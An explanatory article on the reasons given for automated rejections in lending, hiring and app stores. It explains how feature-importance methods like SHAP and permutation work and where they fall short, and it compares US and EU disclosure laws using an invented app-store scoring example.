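# Feature-importance reasons for automated rejections, and what they can and cannot tell the applicant

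## What an automated rejection is and what its reasons are for

An automated rejection is a refusal based on a computer's score for a case. Lenders refuse credit this way, hiring software rejects job applications, and app stores turn away apps. Many of these organisations then give reasons, usually a short list of the facts about the applicant that most affected the score, such as income or the number of late payments. An accurate list can still be of little use, because applicants want reasons for different purposes. Some want to know what to fix before they try again, while others suspect that the record is wrong or that the refusal was unlawful.

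### From features to a decision

The program that does the scoring is a classifier: a model that turns measured facts about a case into a score and, by a threshold, into a decision. Each measured fact is a feature. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, which nobody can observe on the day of the application. It can observe features that tend to go with repayment, such as salary or the share of available credit that the person already uses. From the records of past borrowers, a learning algorithm works out how to combine those features into an estimate. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write the resulting decision in a form that fits most cases. If x stands for the feature values on file, p̂(x) for the model's estimate of the probability of repayment, and τ for the threshold, then:

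approve if p̂(x) > τ; otherwise reject.

The lender's choice of τ is a policy decision. With a higher threshold, the lender rejects more people who would have repaid but approves fewer loans that go bad. Some classifiers score risk instead of merit, and the organisation then rejects applicants with high scores.

The formula also shows where a rejection can go wrong. The values in x are the ones on file, which may differ from the true ones, and p̂ is only an estimate of the true probability. A less obvious weakness is the outcome that the model learned to predict. Mohsen, Karastoyanova and Azzopardi (2022), in *To remove or not remove Mobile Apps?*, trained classifiers on 870,515 apps from Google's app store, 56% of which had since disappeared from it. Given one app that disappeared and one that stayed, their better model assigns the higher risk to the one that disappeared about 79 times in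 100. But the data don't include why an app disappeared. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) point out in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* that a developer who loses interest in a game and withdraws it produces the same label as one whose wallpaper app Google takes down for flooding users with advertisements. A spam app that nobody has caught yet is labeled stable. A high score therefore means that an app resembles apps that disappeared, not necessarily that it breaks the rules, and reasons derived from the score are ambiguous in the same way.

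### Borrowers, job-seekers and developers

Three kinds of applicant meet these systems in different circumstances, and the most familiar is the borrower. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a hypothetical borrower, Aisha, who applies for a mortgage on her first house. The bank's automated system rejects her because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. She at least knows that a decision was made, who made it and which feature counted against her.

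Job-seekers often know less. The hiring-software company Eightfold uses a model that, according to Gizmodo, scores each candidate's match with a position from zero to five. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that two applicants sued the company in January 2026, alleging that candidates receive no notice and no chance to dispute errors. Eightfold says the allegations are without merit. In a larger case, *Mobley v. Workday*, more than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim over Workday's screening tools. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported in June that the company had to face claims that its software unlawfully weeded out applicants. In November, Workday asked the court to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored these people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block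 AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Some job-seekers therefore need to find out whether a classifier played any part in their rejection before they can ask for its reasons.

The third applicant is a software developer who submits an app, or a piece of code, that an automated check flags. Google reports that it kept more than 1.75 million policy-violating apps off its store in 2025. Developers usually have more control over their features than borrowers do. Removing a permission request from an app may take minutes, whereas building a credit history takes years. But developers have not always known which feature to change. Mohsen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that when Google removed a published app, its notices were "very generic" and gave no directions for fixing the app, although the developer could lose the whole account.

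In all three settings, a person may make the final decision after seeing the score. Google's AI models assist human reviewers, and Bot Mutiny reports that Workday says it only supplies the software and made none of the disputed decisions. A recruiter can misuse a sound score or correct a bad one, so the classifier's reasons, which explain only the score, may not fully explain the rejection. Huang and Grote exclude these cases by assuming full automation. This assumption helps show what a classifier's reasons can do, but it makes the applicant's task look easier than it often is.

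### Explaining the model and explaining the case

A lender that scored applicants with a short table of points could read its reasons directly from the table. Few modern classifiers allow this. The app-removal model above combines 11 classifiers, each made of many decision trees, and nobody can follow a case through all of them by eye. Organisations therefore rely on post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output produced by a separate method after training. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes the usual routine in consumer finance. The lender uses a method such as SHAP or LIME to give each feature a number for its part in one applicant's score, then ranks the features and describes the top few in the letter. Because the explanation is calculated separately from the score, it can misdescribe how the model produced that score.

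One has to decide what a method should explain before choosing it. Global importance measures how much a feature matters to the model across all cases. Explaining why a particular application got its score requires a local attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in that score.

Different people also have to answer the two questions. Huang and Grote use the word "justification" for the case that an organisation must make for deploying a model, for instance that it is reliable and performs similarly for different groups. The organisation bears the burden of proof, and experts have to produce the evidence from the model's overall track record. A rejected applicant, usually a layperson, has a complaint about one decision and has to find the fault in it. Good evidence for deploying the model does not show that this decision was sound. A model that is right for 95% of applicants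 is wrong for the other 5%, and the applicant may be among them. A model that performs similarly across groups may still have rejected one particular person because of their race.

### What applicants can use reasons for

Cheon and colleagues list three purposes of the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse: exposing discrimination, correcting wrong data, and showing how to get a better result next time. Legal scholars and philosophers stress a fourth purpose, giving the applicant grounds to challenge the decision. Discrimination and wrong data are both such grounds, but a model can also be wrong about someone whose data are correct and whose protected characteristics played no part.

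Discrimination is hard to establish from a list of features alone. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job-seeker with bipolar disorder whose poor results on personality tests counted against him when he applied for low-skill service jobs. A notice naming the personality test would have pointed him to the right feature, but he would still have had to show that his disorder explained the result and that it had little bearing on the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another candidate with the same test result and notice might have had no such evidence.

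To discover wrong data, an applicant needs to know the value on file. Aisha's debt-to-income ratio might be too high because of a clerical error, a faulty formula or an old record. She can detect any of these by comparing the bank's figure with her own, but hardly from a reason that says only "debt-to-income ratio". Such errors do occur at scale. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports that a three-week coding error in 2022 led the credit bureau Equifax to send lenders inaccurate scores, and that the company has agreed to pay $100 million to settle the resulting lawsuit. If a lender rejected someone in those weeks because Equifax had reported too low a score, the reason "credit score too low" would have correctly described the lender's calculation but not the borrower.

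A reason meant to show applicants what to change must name something they can change. A job-seeker can act on being told that one more internship would have got them an interview, but not on being told that they would have got one if they were three years younger. App stores can give useful advice of this kind even before a decision. Google now checks apps before review for common causes of rejection, such as broken privacy-policy links and improper use of permissions.

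These purposes call for different features. Those that expose discrimination are mostly characteristics people cannot readily change, such as race or age, and advice for the next attempt has to leave those out. Huang and Grote conclude that no single statement of what would have changed the outcome can be expected to serve both purposes. An ordinary list of top features has a similar problem. When a lender ranks features by their weight in the score, the ranking does not reflect how easily the applicant can change them or how likely they are to be wrong or unlawful to use, so the top features may not suit the applicant's purpose.

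### Recourse and contestation

Two applicants who are given the same reason may need to respond differently. Suppose a bank rejects two borrowers because they owe too much for their income. The first does owe too much, so she can pay off a loan and apply again. The second paid off his loan last spring, but the bank's record is out of date, so he should ask the bank to correct the record and reverse the refusal.

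The first borrower seeks recourse, the ability to get a better decision by changing one's own features. The second engages in contestation, which means challenging a past decision as wrong in order to reverse it. Freiesleben and colleagues trace the difference to what each person assumes about the facts. An applicant seeking recourse accepts that the bank judged correctly and that, as things stand, they would not have repaid the loan. Successful recourse therefore changes both the decision and the applicant's actual prospects of repaying. An applicant contesting the decision maintains that they would have repaid, so only the decision needs to change.

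Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a rejection can be wrong by the decision-maker's own standards. First, a bank aims to lend to people who will repay, so it fails in that aim when it refuses someone who would have repaid, even if it made the best possible use of the information it had. Second, a bank commits itself to a threshold, and it breaks its own rule if bad data or a bad estimate leads it to refuse an applicant whose true features put the probability of repayment above that threshold. An applicant may also object to the threshold itself, but that is a dispute about the bank's policy, and showing that the bank misjudged one person will not settle it.

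Recourse and contestation also differ in the relationship between the parties. Recourse is cooperative, as Huang and Grote put it, because the applicant takes the decision to be sound and trusts the advice, whereas contestation is adversarial. The organisation usually selects the reasons, but it may prefer that nobody find the error, since admitting it could damage trust or create liability. Writers differ on how much those reasons have to prove. Huang and Grote ask for enough to show a serious possibility of error, so that a review should begin. Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that would justify reversing the decision, which is a considerably higher standard.

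Reasons are also only one part of a challenge. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, identified the steps of a challenge from written submissions on the subject. A person must first know that a decision exists and that there is a way to contest it, then get access to a review, and then receive the new outcome, which may itself be open to challenge. Many of the submissions treat an explanation as a necessary step. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, interpret European data protection law as letting a person contest a decision without an explanation, though one may help. They add that a challenge may seek either to cancel the decision, as if nobody had decided, or to replace it with a different one.

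An organisation that only tells applicants what to change in effect assumes that its decision was right. If the bank had miscalculated Aisha's ratio and she followed such advice, she would be paying down debt to make up for the bank's mistake.

### An invented app store

For an example small enough to check by hand, take an invented app store that screens each new app on three yes-or-no features. It calculates

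risk = 3P + N + 2SN

and rejects the app if the risk is 2 or more. Each letter equals 1 if the condition in the table holds and 0 if it does not. The last term multiplies S by N, so it adds 2 points only when both equal 1.

| Feature | Equals 1 if | Value for the rejected app |
|---|---|---|
| P | the privacy-policy link is missing | 0 |
| N | the developer account is new | 1 |
| S | the app asks to read text messages | 1 |

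The app has a privacy-policy link, comes from a new account and asks to read text messages. Its risk is 3 × 0 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1 = 3, and the store rejects it.

The formula and its numbers are made up, but they reflect real concerns. Mohsen and colleagues used the privacy-policy link and the requested permissions as features in their model, and Google bars apps from reading text messages for several common purposes, including account verification. Unlike a real store, the invented one has a rule that anyone can read in full. With three yes-or-no features there are only eight possible apps, so a reader can work out the store's decision on each one and compare any stated reason with the rule.

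## What the law requires a rejecting party to say

The invented app store publishes its whole rule. The law rarely requires this of a real lender, employer or app store, but several laws require them to give a rejected applicant some account of the decision. These laws differ in whom they protect, how specific the account must be and whether it must show the applicant what to change. Lenders in the United States have the most detailed duty.

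### Credit in the United States

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later it added other grounds, including race and age, and introduced the adverse action notice. A US creditor that denies credit must give the applicant this notice, which states the principal reasons for the denial. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces the notice partly to the idea that creditors who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate.

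Regulation B, which implements the act, gives a creditor 30 days to tell the applicant its decision once it has the information it normally considers. If the creditor refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Under the regulation, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, it is not enough for the creditor to cite its internal standards or to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

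The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency in charge of the regulation, also publishes official comments on it. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a scoring system produced the refusal, the creditor may name only factors in that system. It must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see what that factor has to do with repaying a loan. The comment gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

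But the creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" without telling the applicant that the residence was too short. Aisha's bank could therefore write only "debt-to-income ratio". The comment does not require it to give the ratio it had on file, the limit it applied or the amount of debt she would have to pay off.

The comment does not set a number of reasons, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help. This advice is hard to follow when ten features contribute about equally to a refusal, because the creditor must give every principal reason and the comment does not specify how large an effect makes a reason principal. It also leaves the method of selecting reasons largely open.

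Lenders often start from the official sample letters. The CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022) tells applicants that a system gave points to each item of information, based on the repayment histories of many customers, and that they did not score enough points. It then lists the reasons, which a lender can choose from a checklist, but only if they are true. According to the instructions to the forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces, ticking the closest item is not enough when the lender used a different factor. For example, a lender that counts only bank references should say that the applicant had too few of them, because "insufficient credit references" would mislead someone who has good references from a finance company.

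The comments also cover refusals in which a person reviews the application after the classifier scores it. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the officer looked at features the model also scored. If the score falls into a gray band and the officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that ran SHAP on its classifier and sent the top features to everyone it refused would break this rule for each refused applicant who had passed the scoring stage.

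Many borrowers receive a second list of reasons, which is easy to confuse with the first. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit score must disclose the score and up to four factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is among them. Those factors explain the credit bureau's score, while the principal reasons explain the lender's refusal. Under the CFPB's comment, disclosing the score factors does not satisfy the duty to disclose the principal reasons. According to the Federal Reserve's summary of the act, the lender must also name the bureau and state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The lender must also tell the consumer how to get a free copy of the credit report. That copy may be more useful than the reasons to the borrower whose bank did not know he had paid off his loan, because it shows the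 individual entries.

If the invented store had to follow the US credit rules, it could give "age of developer account" and "permission to read text messages" as its reasons for rejecting the app. The store scored both factors, and the third factor, the privacy-policy link, added nothing to the risk. The store would not have to disclose that two of the three risk points arise only because those two conditions occur together, or that dropping the permission would lower the risk from 3 to 1 and get the app accepted.

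### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular saying that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to credit decisions based on complex algorithms, so a lender could not excuse a vague notice on the grounds that nobody understands its model. A 2023 circular added that lenders could not use the checklist in the sample forms when none of its items described the real reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). They were among 67 documents withdrawn together, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

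As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the act and the official comments still stand after the withdrawal, and they already require accurate reasons whatever kind of model the lender uses. The bureau did not say that the circulars had misread the law on notices. It explained that it now wants to issue guidance only where this reduces the burden on companies, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". However, it also announced that it would not give priority to pursuing companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance, and that it would cut back its own enforcement to what the statutes require, leaving more to other federal agencies and the states.

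An April 2026 rule affects what applicants can do with a reason for rejection. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful discrimination if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no legitimate justification. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes the test, on the ground that the act's wording does not provide for it. The change took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress. The rule does not amend the section on notices. Regulation B still bans treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, and deliberately using a neutral criterion as a proxy for one.

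If a lender's notices often give "length of residence" as a reason, and that criterion excludes far more applicants of one race than of others, the pattern alone does not violate the act on the bureau's present reading. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question, and opponents are challenging the rule. A consumer law center representing the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers announced their suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

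### Hiring in the United States

American job-seekers have no equivalent of the adverse action notice, because federal law does not generally require employers to tell candidates why they were rejected. The Fair Credit Reporting Act helps only when an employer relies on a report from an outside agency, such as a background check. The employer must then give the candidate a copy of the report before acting on it. The candidate can check the report for errors but cannot see how the employer weighed its contents.

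It is disputed whether a match score from a hiring-software company counts as such a report. The CFPB argued in a 2024 circular that the act can cover algorithmic scores that outside companies supply to employers, but it withdrew that circular and the two on credit in May 2025. The lawsuit against Eightfold may show how much the act requires without the bureau's support.

### The European right to an explanation

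European law regulates the use of personal data, so the same rules apply to lenders and employers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting without human intervention. The right has exceptions, including when the automated decision is necessary for a contract or the person has consented to it. In those two cases the person can still demand human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person also has a right to request "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the organisation that controls the data.

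Many organisations buy scores from another company but make the final decision themselves, so it may be unclear which of the two must explain a rejection. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau (C-634/21). According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bureau then cannot avoid Article 22 on the grounds that the bank made the final decision. A company that sells hiring scores in Europe could face the same argument.

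It was unclear how much the explanation must contain until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. When she asked how it had reached the result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found the explanation inadequate, but the parties then argued about what would be adequate. An expert in the case recommended giving her the mathematical formula, her data, the value assigned to her on each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

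The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. In the Court's view, neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, because an ordinary person cannot readily understand them. The company does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm, but the complexity of its calculations does not excuse it from explaining them. The explanation must at least let the person understand which of their data the system used.

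The judgment also goes against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's 2017 reading, which separated the right to contest a decision from any right to an explanation. The Court reasoned that people cannot make full use of their right to contest a decision if they cannot understand the reasons for it.

One passage comes close to requiring advice on what to change. The Court said the Austrian judges could find an explanation sufficiently transparent if it told CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. For the invented store, it might read: "If your app had not asked to read text messages, its risk would have been 1 and we would have accepted it." But the Court offered this as one acceptable form of explanation, and it did not say the person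 must be able to make the change. CK's data included her date of birth, so telling her that an older applicant would have got the contract could also fit the passage.

The Court did not consider ranked lists of features, such as those SHAP and LIME produce. Such a list shows which data mattered most, so it partly meets the requirement. But a list of feature names alone would probably not be enough, because it does not explain the procedure or principles by which the data led to the result. The word "actually" also matters, because a list that misdescribes the model would not explain what the company did, even if it were easy to read.

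A different part of Article 15 gives the person access to their data, so they can check it for errors. Aisha could ask a European bank for the debt-to-income ratio it has on file for her.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could withhold further details to protect trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court found that rule incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to keep information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much of it, if any, the person may see.

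### European rules for credit and high-risk AI

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, so it does not apply when a person takes a real part in the decision. Two newer laws partly close this gap.

Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee signs off at the end. On request, the lender must give the consumer a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also state their point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal. The article does not require the lender to say what would have led to approval. The directive does not cover mortgages, so it would not have helped Aisha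 with her first house.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers more than credit. Its "high-risk" uses include analysing CVs as well as assessing loan applications (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). Article 86 gives a person who believes such a system has significantly harmed them a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used it. These must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A rejected job-seeker could learn whether the recruiter relied on a score or only glanced at it. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so it matters most when a human made the final decision.

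It is not certain that people can already use Article 86. The AI Act still applies generally from 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. An amending law postponed the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it appears to apply now. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and a company could argue that it has no high-risk system until those rules apply. The postponed sections also contain the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them, so until December 2027 a job-seeker may have a right to an explanation of a score without having been told that the score exists.

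### Apps and their developers

These laws give app developers little help, because submitting an app is not applying for credit and the GDPR protects natural persons, not companies. In the EU, developers can instead use the rules for online platforms.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act has applied to hosting services in general, including app stores, since February 2024. A store that removes an app, or makes it less visible, because the app is illegal or breaks the store's terms must give the developer a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must identify the facts the store relied on and the law or contract term at issue, and explain why the app conflicts with it. It must also disclose any use of automated means in the decision and describe how to seek redress. The statement must be as precise as the circumstances reasonably allow.

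Ordinary feature-importance reasons fit Article 17 badly. The invented store rejected its app partly because the developer account was new. That would be a proper reason under US credit rules, since the store scored it, but it would not be enough under Article 17 unless the store's terms excluded new accounts. The store can use a classifier to choose which apps to examine, but a high score is not a breach of contract. The store would still have to find a rule that the app broke, such as a ban on reading text messages to verify accounts, and state the facts that show the breach.

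The platform-to-business regulation of 2019 gives business users a similar right. When a platform restricts or suspends its service to a business, Article 4 requires the platform to give a statement that refers to the specific facts and the relevant ground in its terms. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing this regulation, so it is the less secure basis for a complaint. Both laws fit the removal of a published app more clearly than the rejection of a new one, because their wording concerns restrictions on something a user already has or has supplied.

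In practice, the stores also cite rules. Apple's reviewers have usually named the numbered guideline that an app fails, and the developer can reply to them or appeal. Google sends an email about the action with instructions for an appeal, but its enforcement policy has warned that a notice may not mention every violation. A developer who corrects everything in the notice may therefore still not get the app back into the store. A US lender could not use such a warning to excuse omitting a principal reason.

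### The duties compared

None of these laws plainly requires the rejecting party to tell the applicant what to change, though some make that easier to work out than others.

| Law | Who owes reasons to whom | What the reasons must contain | Help with what to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | Creditor to credit applicant | The principal reasons, specific and true to the factors used | Names the factor; need not say how it counted |
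| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | User of a credit score to consumer | The score and up to four or five key factors behind it | Names the factors; a free report shows the entries |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | Controller of the data to the person, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied, in plain language | May state how different data would have changed the result |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) (EU) | Lender to consumer, on request | The logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | Not required; the consumer can ask for a review |
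| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | User of a high-risk system to the person affected, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not required |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 (EU) | Hosting service, such as an app store, to its user | The facts, the rule at issue, why the content conflicts with it, and any automated means | Often implied by the rule and the facts |
| Platform-to-business regulation, Article 4 (EU) | Platform to business user | The specific facts and the ground in the terms | Often implied by the ground and the facts |

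## Why overall feature importance does not explain one rejection

US credit law requires a lender to give the factors that counted against a particular applicant. The ranking that a lender or an app store can get most easily is global importance, which ranks features across all cases at once and is often calculated by the software used to train the classifier. If an organisation copied the top few features into every rejection letter, every applicant would get the same reasons, whatever was in their file.

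### Splits and gains

The oldest measures of global importance come from decision trees. A tree sorts cases through a series of splits, each of which tests a single feature, such as whether an app's privacy-policy link is missing. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, describe two common ways of summarising a model built from many trees. One is to count the splits that use a feature, and the other is to add up the feature's gain, the amount by which its splits reduce the model's error on the training data.

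Split count and gain can both rank features wrongly, as a small tree in the same paper shows. The tree scores disease risk from two symptoms. It gives 0 to a patient without a cough, 10 to one with only a cough, and 90 to one with a cough and a fever. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, a cough adds 50 points on average and a fever adds 40, so cough matters more. But fever ranks first by split count, because the tree splits on fever twice and on cough once. Fever also ranks first by gain, because with one patient per combination, the fever splits remove 3,200 units of squared error and the cough split removes 2,500.

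Gain also favours features with many possible values over yes-or-no features, according to *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn. This bias can make the length of an app's description look more important than it is, compared with the presence of a privacy-policy link.

### Shuffling a feature

A third method works for any model, not only for trees. It starts with the model's accuracy on a set of cases, preferably ones the model was not trained on. The analyst then shuffles one feature's values among the cases, so that each applicant gets somebody else's income, for example, and measures the accuracy again. The more the accuracy falls, the more the model relied on that feature. Because the result depends on the shuffle, the analyst repeats it K times and takes the average:

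importance of a feature = s − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

Here s is the accuracy before shuffling, and s₁ to s_K are the accuracies after each shuffle. In the symptom example, this method correctly ranks cough above fever.

Shuffling can give misleading scores for correlated features. If a model can get nearly the same information from two features, shuffling one of them barely reduces its performance, and both may look unimportant. In scikit-learn's example with breast cancer data, no feature looks important. Shuffling can also overstate importance, because changing one feature by itself creates combinations that do not occur in reality. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) explains that the measured importance then depends heavily on the model's predictions for cases unlike any it was trained on. In simulated data, *TRIP* (2025) found that this inflated the importance of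 two correlated features, while the scores of the independent features were about right.

Some features in app data depend on each other. Mohsen and colleagues mark a developer as a spammer only if the developer has more than 50 apps, and they record the number of apps as a separate feature. Shuffling the spammer mark would produce spammers with a single app, which is impossible by definition.

### Averaging local attributions

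The last method starts from the numbers SHAP gives each feature in a single case. The next section explains how they are calculated. Kulkarni and Stamp (2024), in *XAI and Android Malware Models*, arrange these numbers in a table with a row for each app and a column for each feature. Each row explains the result for one app, and the whole table describes the model. To get a feature's global importance, an analyst drops the minus signs in its column and takes the average. Dropping the signs keeps cases where the feature raised the score from cancelling out cases where it lowered it, but also removes the direction of the effect.

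Overall importance averages a feature's effect across everyone, so a feature that shifts every score slightly can rank level with one that shifts a few people's scores a great deal. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a model to predict deaths among 14,407 people from 79 features, many of them medical measurements. Some measurements had low global importance but a very large effect on the predictions for the few people whose values were far outside the normal range. If an insurer had used the model to refuse life insurance, a letter based on the global ranking would have left out the main reason for refusing those people.

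A small average also does not prove that the model ignores a feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that this conclusion is safe if the analyst first shuffles every column of the data independently and averages over the resulting artificial cases. Lenders usually average over their real applicants instead, so they do not have this guarantee when they tell someone that their postcode played no part.

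A feature's effect can also depend on the person's other features. In the mortality model, a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Oh's *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) found that in a model of medical insurance costs, the part of smoking's effect that depends on a person's other features changes sign at a body-mass index of 30. A single figure for smoking averages over people on both sides of that threshold. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) points out that income alone may determine one loan applicant's result and still be a poor guide to the model's decisions in general.

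### The invented store's ranking

The invented app store is simple enough that we can calculate global importance exactly. Suppose that 40% of submitted apps lack a privacy-policy link (P = 1), 30% come from a new account (N = 1) and 20% ask to read text messages (S = 1), and that these features are independent. The share of each kind of app is the product of three percentages. Apps like the rejected one make up 60% × 30% × 20% = 3.6% of submissions.

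| P | N | S | Share of apps | Risk | Decision | Single feature that reverses a rejection if set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.6% | 0 | accept | – |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 8.4% | 0 | accept | – |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 14.4% | 1 | accept | – |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.6% | 3 | reject | N or S |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 22.4% | 3 | reject | P |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5.6% | 3 | reject | P |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9.6% | 4 | reject | P |
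| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.4% | 6 | reject | none |

A simple measure of a feature's global importance is the share of decisions that change when the feature is set to 0 in every application. This share is 22.4 + 5.6 + 9.6 = 37.6% for P and 3.6% each for N and S. By this measure, P, the missing link, is about ten times as important as N or S.

The app in the fourth row has a privacy-policy link, so the store's most important feature added nothing to its risk. If the store gave "missing privacy-policy link" as the main reason for every rejection, it would be wrong for 3.6 of every 43.6 rejected apps, or roughly one in twelve.

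The figures for N and S also don't show that these features work together, since both figures come from the same 3.6% of apps. An established developer can request the permission without adding any risk, but readers can't tell this from the ranking.

Even here, the result depends on the method. Shuffling P instead of setting it to 0 would change 45.1% of the store's decisions, compared with 5.0% for shuffling N and 5.8% for shuffling S. The link still comes first, but N and S are no longer tied.

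### A study of apps removed from Google Play

In a 2022 study, Mohsen and colleagues turned a global ranking into advice for developers. In 2017 they collected the store pages of about two million Android apps, and over the following year they downloaded the program files of slightly more than half. They then checked three times, between December 2018 and June 2019, whether each app was still in the store. They counted an app as removed if it was missing every time and as stable if it was there every time. They excluded about 91,000 apps whose status changed between checks, as well as apps with incomplete data. This left 870,515 apps, 56% of which had been removed from the store.

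They trained two models with XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The user model, meant to help people choose apps that would stay in the store, used 47 features, including ratings and downloads. It averaged 11 XGBoost classifiers, each trained on a different random sample with equal numbers of removed and stable apps. The developer model was meant for use before release, so it left out ten features that do not exist until an app is published. The remaining 37 included the content rating, description length, the types of permission requested, and whether the developer gave a website and a privacy-policy link. A single XGBoost classifier worked best for this model.

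The researchers measured each model's area under the curve (AUC), which is how often it gives the higher risk to the removed app in a random pair of one removed app and one that stayed in the store. Guessing gives 0.5. The user model reached 0.792 and the developer model 0.762, so leaving out the ratings and downloads lowered the AUC only slightly. The University of Groningen's press release *Machine learning models identify apps that will likely violate Google Play store* (2022) mistakenly reported these figures as 79.2% and 76.2% "accuracy". Accuracy is the share of apps classified correctly, and it depends on the threshold.

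XGBoost also produced importance scores. The top three features in the user model were the content rating, the privacy-policy link and the developer's website. In the developer model they were a content rating of "Teen", the privacy-policy link and the spammer mark. Mohsen and colleagues concluded that both models show the importance of including a privacy-policy link when submitting an app. They hoped developers would use the model to review and fix their apps before submission.

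It is unclear which kind of importance they measured. They write that a feature scores higher if trees use it more often for key decisions, which could mean split count, gain or a mixture. XGBoost's *Python API Reference* lists several options, including the number of splits and the average gain per split. These can rank features quite differently, because a feature used in few splits, each with a large gain, scores high on average gain and low on split count.

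### Whether the advice would keep an app in the store

Adding a privacy-policy link will probably lower the risk that the model predicts, but it may not make removal less likely. The model is an outside attempt to use public information to predict what happens to apps, not Google's own model. The data included only published apps, so the model could not learn from any that Google rejected before publication.

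The label "removed" also covers apps that their owners withdrew, and Mohsen and colleagues did not separate these apps or estimate their number. If developers who neglect their apps tend to omit the link and later withdraw the app, the link would rank high even if Google never removed an app for lacking one.

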